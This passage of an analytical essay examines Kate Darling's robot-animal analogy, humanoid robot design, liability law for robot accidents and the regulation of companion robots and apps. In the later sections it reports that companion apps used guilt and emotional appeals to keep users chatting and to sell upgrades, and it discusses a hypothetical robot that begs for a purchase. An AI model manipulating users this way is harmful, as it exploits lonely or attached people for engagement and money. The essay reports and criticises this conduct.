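Marinetto, a management scholar at Cardiff University, gave the book one of its warmest reviews. He considered comparing robots to animals more "intellectually robust and ethically grounded" than comparing them to humans, because it calms panic about robots replacing people and directs attention to how people design and use robots. He likened Darling to Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who annoyed MIT's AI researchers in 1965 by comparing their work to alchemy. The comparison was a compliment in 2021, but it is less clearly one now that computers do much of what Dreyfus doubted they could.

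Amanda Turnbull (2022), in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, discussed the charge of false determinism. She read the "new breed" idea as a way to see robots as an addition to the kinds of things that exist, not as substitutes for humans. *Publishers Weekly* (2021) called the book "upbeat if inconsistent". Its reviewer found it entertaining and good enough as a primer, but complained of tangents that don't hold together, such as one on the cat lady stereotype. Beba Cibralic (2022), in *Essays in Philosophy*, found the arguments stimulating though "not always persuasive".

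The most substantial criticism comes from Grommé and colleagues, who like the book but reasonably ask whether a history as flawed as ours with animals will lead to anything desirable. Darling acknowledges that people have treated most animals as tools and products, but she draws her lessons for the workplace mainly from the partnerships that went well. Our history with animals includes both honeyguides and battery hens, and we can't learn from that history alone which relationship to imitate.

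They also argue that Darling uses examples from many cultures mostly to show that people everywhere relate to animals in similar ways, and says less about how cultures differ. One exception is her discussion of Japan, where people hold funerals for robot dogs as well as real ones. She connects this with Shinto, in which objects can have spirits. If such beliefs matter as much as she suggests, forecasts based on Western pet owners may not apply elsewhere.

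### The case against humanoid robots

Many companies are now building humanoid robots, usually arguing that the world is built for humans, with stairs, door handles and tools to match. Darling called this "a total fallacy" in her interview with Selinger, because a human shape is often unnecessary and engineers struggle to make it convincing. She recommends learning from Pixar's animators, who can give an object emotion and intent without making it look like a person. In the Duke lecture she added that cities suit only able-bodied humans. If cities were properly accessible, she said, "we'd have cheaper and better robots too", presumably because more robots could use wheels.

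Her favorite cautionary example is Marty, a robot about six feet tall, with large googly eyes, that patrols Stop & Shop supermarkets in the United States. It looks for spills and alerts the staff over the intercom. Its designers also meant it to check shelf stock, which might have justified its price, but about two years later the chain still hadn't introduced this function. Customers complained that Marty got in the way of their carts and that its eyes seemed to be watching everything. Darling's colleague Daniella DiPaola analyzed tweets about the robot and found that negative comments spiked when the stores celebrated its birthday with cake and balloons.

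Marty supports the claim that humanlike features can backfire when a robot is bad at the social role they suggest. Darling compares it with Clippy, the animated paperclip that irritated users of Microsoft Office. Marty is weak evidence against humanoid robots, though, because it has no arms or legs.

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction* (2026), Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues tested something close to this claim. They had 50 men talk with Pepper, the humanoid robot from Riddoch and Cross's mallet study. For half of them, Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for the others it spoke the same lines without moving. In each of three rounds, the men made small decisions, such as which item to take to a desert island, and Pepper tried to change their minds. It behaved well for two rounds, but in the third it interrupted,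 made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons. Its influence over the men's decisions then fell by more than half.

The researchers conclude that errors are more damaging for an expressive robot. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that brain regions involved in thinking about other minds became more active when the animated Pepper misbehaved, as if the men were reacting to rudeness rather than a malfunction. Their levels of oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, also rose, and those with higher levels trusted the robot less. The evidence that expressiveness makes people less willing to follow a faulty robot's advice is more tentative, because trust fell sharply for both versions and the chain linking brain activity, oxytocin, trust and decisions comes from exploratory analyses. In *When expressive humanoid robots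 are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) describe the difference mainly as one in how participants' brains handled the errors.

Both versions were also the same humanoid robot, so the experiment supports Darling's warning about social cues but doesn't show that people would be more forgiving of a robot with a different shape.

### What investors expect of humanoids

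At Talent Arena, Darling also said that expectations for humanoids were too high, and that false hopes were the greatest risk to investment in the technology. Chatbots learned from huge amounts of text on the internet, but robots have no comparable supply of data about how to move safely through the physical world. Companies are still investing heavily. Sonia Shah's *They're coming for our bodies* (2026) reports that Tesla has converted car assembly lines in Fremont, California, to build its Optimus humanoid, and that Morgan Stanley predicts more than a billion humanoids by 2050. Shah, a critic of the industry, expects the project to fail.

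These plans reflect companies' hopes and don't demonstrate what humanoids can do. Even if humanoids eventually work well, a robot of another shape may suit a particular job better. Darling's case seems strongest for flat factory floors, where legs add cost and the risk of falling, and weaker for houses with stairs.

### Machines that talk and reason

The analogy works less well for machines that talk. A dog can follow a few commands, but it can't discuss a plan, explain a mistake or draft a letter. *The New Breed* is mainly about physical robots, though Darling wrote that much of its framing also applies to AI more broadly. Robots that run on language models make it difficult to separate physical robots from other AI.

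Darling's argument about work relies on animals having different skills from ours. At Duke she called the comparison between artificial and human intelligence "the wrong analogy", noting that machines can beat people at narrow tasks while struggling with basic movement. The word "narrow" is out of date. A single language model can now write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Its strengths and weaknesses still differ from a person's, so Darling is right that it isn't an artificial human. But an employer can still replace someone with a machine that does enough of the same work.

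The pet comparison is also less reassuring when a machine can converse, because people may ask it for advice about matters such as their marriage. Taylor Reasin, a Duke student who met Darling before the lecture, arrived skeptical of the analogy because a student technology club had discussed many cases of people romanticizing AI and using it as a substitute for relationships. Darling shares some of this concern. She told the Duke audience that it is "really dangerous" for people to think they are in a relationship with an AI agent, a stronger warning than she gives about robot dogs.

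Darling still used the analogy at Talent Arena in 2026, where she recommended the history of human partnerships with animals as a model and said that recreating human abilities makes technology "boring" when it could do so much more. Her advice about what to build doesn't depend on whether today's machines resemble animals. As a description of those machines, the analogy fits a robot vacuum cleaner or a mine-clearing machine far better than it fits a companion app, which has no body and talks to its user as a friend.

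## Who answers for harm, and what Darling wants regulated

A robot can hurt someone in a way that neither its maker nor its owner foresaw. Robot accidents aren't entirely new: starting in the 1970s, some American offices used mail-delivery robots that beeped to announce themselves but, as Darling recounts in *The New Breed*, often ran into people or pinned them against a wall. Those robots followed barcodes on the floor, so the fault lay fairly clearly with their designers. When a robot makes more of its own decisions, it may not be obvious who is at fault for an accident, and some scholars and politicians have suggested holding the robot itself responsible. Darling thinks this repeats the old mistake of holding animals responsible for harm.

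### Pigs on trial

For several centuries, European courts put animals on trial. In a 2021 interview with WIRED, Darling described cases against a pig that had chewed off a child's ear and against rats and locusts that had destroyed crops. The animals had defense lawyers, and courts acquitted some and sentenced others to death. Darling admits the comparison with robots is partly a joke, but she sees the same error in proposals to give robots a legal status like a corporation's, with rights and responsibilities of their own.

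The third chapter of *The New Breed* offers an older alternative. Darling told Selinger that blaming a runaway robot is as absurd as blaming a tiger that escaped through a zookeeper's negligence. She also pointed to laws on ancient clay tablets about oxen that wander into the street and hurt someone. In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she said people have "always found ways to assign responsibility to the humans".

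The ancient laws were less helpful to victims than this suggests. Under the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, the owner of an ox that gored a passerby to death had to pay the family only if the authorities had warned him that the ox was dangerous and he had failed to blunt its horns or restrain it. The rule in Exodus is similar, except that it also required people to stone the ox. Under both codes, the owner owed nothing when the harm was unforeseen, which is the case Darling wants to solve. The codes are better evidence for the narrower point that lawmakers can decide such cases by asking what the owner knew.

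### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Animal law uses both negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and strict liability, which applies even if they were careful. In most American states, someone who keeps a wild animal such as a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, so Darling's zookeeper might have to pay even if he had locked the cage properly (some courts are more lenient with public zoos). Under the traditional rule for dogs and oxen, owners are strictly liable only if they knew the animal was dangerous. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence. Many states have since made dog owners strictly liable for bites.

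The rules also vary by place. English law traditionally made farmers pay when their cattle strayed onto a neighbor's land, while much of the American West let cattle roam and expected landowners to fence them out. Darling wants lawmakers to learn from this variety. In a passage from the book quoted by InsideHook, she denies that robots should be treated "exactly like animals under the law" and argues only that there are more options than turning machines into moral agents.

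Product liability holds makers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but usually doesn't need to prove that the maker was careless. The law on straying oxen has no close equivalent, because an ox isn't a designed product.

### A delivery robot knocks someone down

Suppose a restaurant owns a sidewalk delivery robot. One night the manufacturer sends a software update that makes its robots pass closer to pedestrians, to save time. The next morning the robot knocks down a woman leaving a shop, and she breaks her wrist. The restaurant has followed the manual, and its robot has never touched anyone before.

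| Rule | Whom she sues | What she has to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper of a dog (traditional rule) | The restaurant | It was careless, or knew the robot was dangerous | She gets nothing |
| Keeper of a tiger | The restaurant | The robot injured her | The restaurant pays |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | A defect in the robot injured her | The manufacturer pays, if passing so close made the robot defective |

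The dog rule works because a dog has a fairly stable character, which its owner gets to know, but an update can change a robot's behavior overnight. If the same software had already knocked people down in other cities, the manufacturer would probably know and the restaurant wouldn't. The tiger rule gets the woman her money, but from the restaurant, which neither wrote the update nor had any way to check it. The restaurant would then have to recover its loss from the manufacturer.

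Product liability suits this accident better, though it wouldn't suit every accident. If the restaurant overloaded the robot or ignored a recall, its own negligence would matter more. And there may be no defect if the woman stepped backward into a robot that was behaving as safely as anyone could expect.

### Owners and makers

Schaerer and colleagues' "Robots as Animals" framework would hold the owner of a semi-autonomous machine liable for "negligent supervision", as the owner of a domesticated animal is. Johnson and Verdicchio objected that an animal's owner only trains a creature that already exists, whereas a manufacturer creates the robot. They would also apply negligence and strict liability to robots, but because robots are unpredictable products rather than because they resemble animals.

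In *Are robots like animals?*, Danaher doubts Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that humans have complete knowledge of a robot's circuitry, because teams assemble robots from other people's parts and some of the software is opaque even to experts. He also points out that people could control animals much more than they do. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Nobody requires farmers to install such a device, mainly because it would be cruel. Danaher concludes that how much control we expect from an owner depends partly on the moral status of the thing owned.

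This is a good reply to the claim about complete knowledge. But it doesn't help the restaurant, whose problem is that the manufacturer kept control of the robot after selling it.

Darling's closest reply to the objection came on Science Friday, when the host asked about self-driving cars. She said people should look for accountability in "the manufacturer, the trainer". She worried that the law would instead blame the car, or a driver who had been told to watch the road constantly while the machine did 99% of the work. She largely agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio about who should be held accountable. Comparing a car to a horse makes it silly to blame the car, but it most naturally suggests blaming the rider, and blaming the driver is one of the outcomes she wants to avoid.

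Her worry about drivers is reasonable. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Civil courts can split responsibility. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and assigned the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone.

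According to Grommé and colleagues, the book's suggestions include robotics commissions, licenses for owners or operators, mandatory training and disclosure of risks. Licenses and training would help with careless owners, but they would have done little for the woman outside the shop. A duty to disclose what an update changes might have helped her.

### Robots as legal persons

In 2016 the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs suggested a legal status for robots that would make the machines themselves liable for harm. A victim could then claim against the robot even when no human was at fault. But a robot has only the money someone gives it, so a manufacturer could use this status to limit what it pays. Compulsory insurance, which most countries already require for cars, could compensate victims without making the robot a legal person. The committee's suggestion was not adopted,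 as InsideHook notes.

Two US states, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and also bar AI systems from marrying. These laws fit Darling's view that machines shouldn't answer for harm, but they don't settle the harder question of which human or company should.

### The EU's new rules

The EU has mostly answered it with product liability. It has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that manufacturers can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, for as long as they control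 the software. This is almost exactly the delivery-robot case. Courts may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so most robots already on the streets stay under the old rules. Some countries are also late. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet submitted its bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

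A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's negligent use of AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and renewed calls for new rules. In October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules. A Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

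In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and whether software counts as a product is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a companion app, to proceed after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a verdict.

Another limit of the new EU rules is that they cover harm to people but not lost money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). This matters for Darling's other main concern, because although someone can claim if a robot breaks their wrist, product liability will probably not help if it persuades a lonely owner to spend too much on upgrades.

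### Attachment as a sales technique

Selinger asked Darling about a scenario from Woodrow Hartzog, a privacy scholar whose family named its Roomba Rocco. Hartzog imagines replacing it with a model that has a cute face and a voice. One day the new Rocco sputters as though it were sick, calls him Daddy and warns that it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Darling replied that the problem was urgent and that consumer protection law should deal with it before designers learn to make compelling robots. She had concluded from shopping malls, casinos and phones that companies will use design to manipulate customers.

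Darling worries less about children than one might expect, because watchdog groups look out for them and many countries have laws to protect them. Adults have fewer protections. She told WIRED that people may reveal more to a robot than they would willingly enter in a database, and that they might pay to keep a robot "alive". She thinks the comparison with pets fails on privacy, because a dog can't pass on its owner's secrets.

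Consumer law already covers some of this. In 2014 Apple agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to refund at least $32.5 million for in-app purchases that children had made without their parents' permission. But that case was about missing consent, and Hartzog would consent to Rocco's upgrade and might even feel relieved afterwards. A regulator would need to object to how the robot got his consent.

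Begging robots are still mostly hypothetical, but some companion apps already use similar techniques. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in 2025 that popular companion apps often responded to a user's goodbye with guilt or another emotional appeal, and that these replies kept people chatting longer. In December 2024, the maker of Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working, so parents had to explain the robots' "death" to their children.

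Designers are also learning what makes a robot compelling. The University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes a study in which 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets and ranked combinations of faces and voices on Qoobo, a robot cushion with a tail. Volunteers ranked animal-like and anime-style faces highly, and faces created a connection better than sounds did. The researchers want to make better companions, but a company could use the same findings to sell upgrades.

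Customers may not object to being persuaded, either. For *Children's Perspectives of Advertising with Social Robots* (2022), which Darling co-wrote, DiPaola, Ostrowski and colleagues asked 62 children aged 9 to 12 to design advertising policies for robots. The children preferred that robots advertise through casual conversation, partly because they found it more pleasant and personal. Such advertising is also harder to recognize, so a rule based on what users like could permit the more deceptive approach.

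### "No one else has an incentive"

At Duke in spring 2026, Darling said that some companion apps had used emotional cues to sell upgrades, and that users suffered real distress when features disappeared. She called regulation the only remedy, because "No one else has an incentive to do anything." According to Duke Sanford, she also thinks current laws weren't written for products that act like friends while quietly collecting data.

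This is slightly too strong, since a company can lose customers if the public thinks it manipulates them. But companies have tended to act late. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from regulators. Darling's employer gives little reason to discount her argument, because the rules she wants would mainly affect companion products, which are not Hyundai's main business.

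Education is an alternative to regulation, and a master's thesis for which Darling was a reader tested it. In *How does my robot know who I am?*, DiPaola (2021) gave 75 fourth- and fifth-grade students a Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, to live with for two months. One group took a six-week online course on how social robots work and affect society, another learned to program Jibo, a third did some of both, and the rest had no lessons.

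At the end, the children rated Jibo's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The 38 who had taken lessons on society trusted it less than the 37 who hadn't (U = 487.5, p = 0.028). If all 75 answered, this U means that the child without the lessons gave the higher rating in a little under two-thirds of all possible pairings between the groups, counting each tie as half. Learning to program the robot made no significant difference to how close the children felt to it.

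Darling told the Duke audience that the ethics and society curriculum was the only thing that made "a slight difference" to trust. That is accurate, but we can't tell from the study whether the ethics content caused the difference, because the same lessons also covered technical topics such as computer vision. DiPaola also measured trust with a single question, asked only at the end, and put children who couldn't or didn't want to attend classes in the group without lessons. The groups may therefore have differed from the start.

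Children who took the lessons liked Jibo as much, used it as often and felt as close to it as children who didn't, which may be the more important result. This fits Darling's view that people respond socially even to machines they understand well. It also suggests that teaching people about manipulation might make them warier without making them less attached, so customers may still pay because they are attached.

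### Rules for companion apps

The first American laws on companion chatbots rely heavily on reminding users that they aren't talking to a human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion apps to tell users this at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. Apps must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement on suicide and makes apps disclose that they are AI where a reasonable person could be misled. Apps must give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours. The California law also lets people sue if a violation injures them.

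The suicide procedures address a serious danger, but the reminders are a weak response to the problem Darling describes, since Hartzog already knows that Rocco is a vacuum cleaner. An early version of the California bill came closer to addressing that problem. It would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use, but legislators removed that part. The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since February 2025, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and a plea for a $10 upgrade may not meet that standard.

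Regulators have also used their existing powers. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in 2025, partly for processing users' data without a proper legal basis. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots. The orders were requests for information, not findings that any company had broken the law.

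The main argument against going further is that strict rules would deny lonely people something that helps them. De Freitas and colleagues have also found that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. It is less clear that longer use helps. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that those who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

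Sudden restrictions can also hurt users. In February 2023, the month Italy first ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, the company removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users were distraught and said their companions had changed personality or died. Their reaction shows how much power the company had over them, which supports Darling's case for regulation. It is also a good reason for regulators to avoid abrupt changes to products people already depend on.

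The argument from loneliness is much stronger against bans than against limits on how companies sell. Darling has said little about what her rules would contain, but she wants nursing homes to be able to use robot seals, and a seal can be just as soothing without asking for money. A company that can't use emotional appeals to sell upgrades might charge more at the start or abandon the product. Some lonely people could lose out as a result, though those who bought a robot would at least see the price before they became attached.
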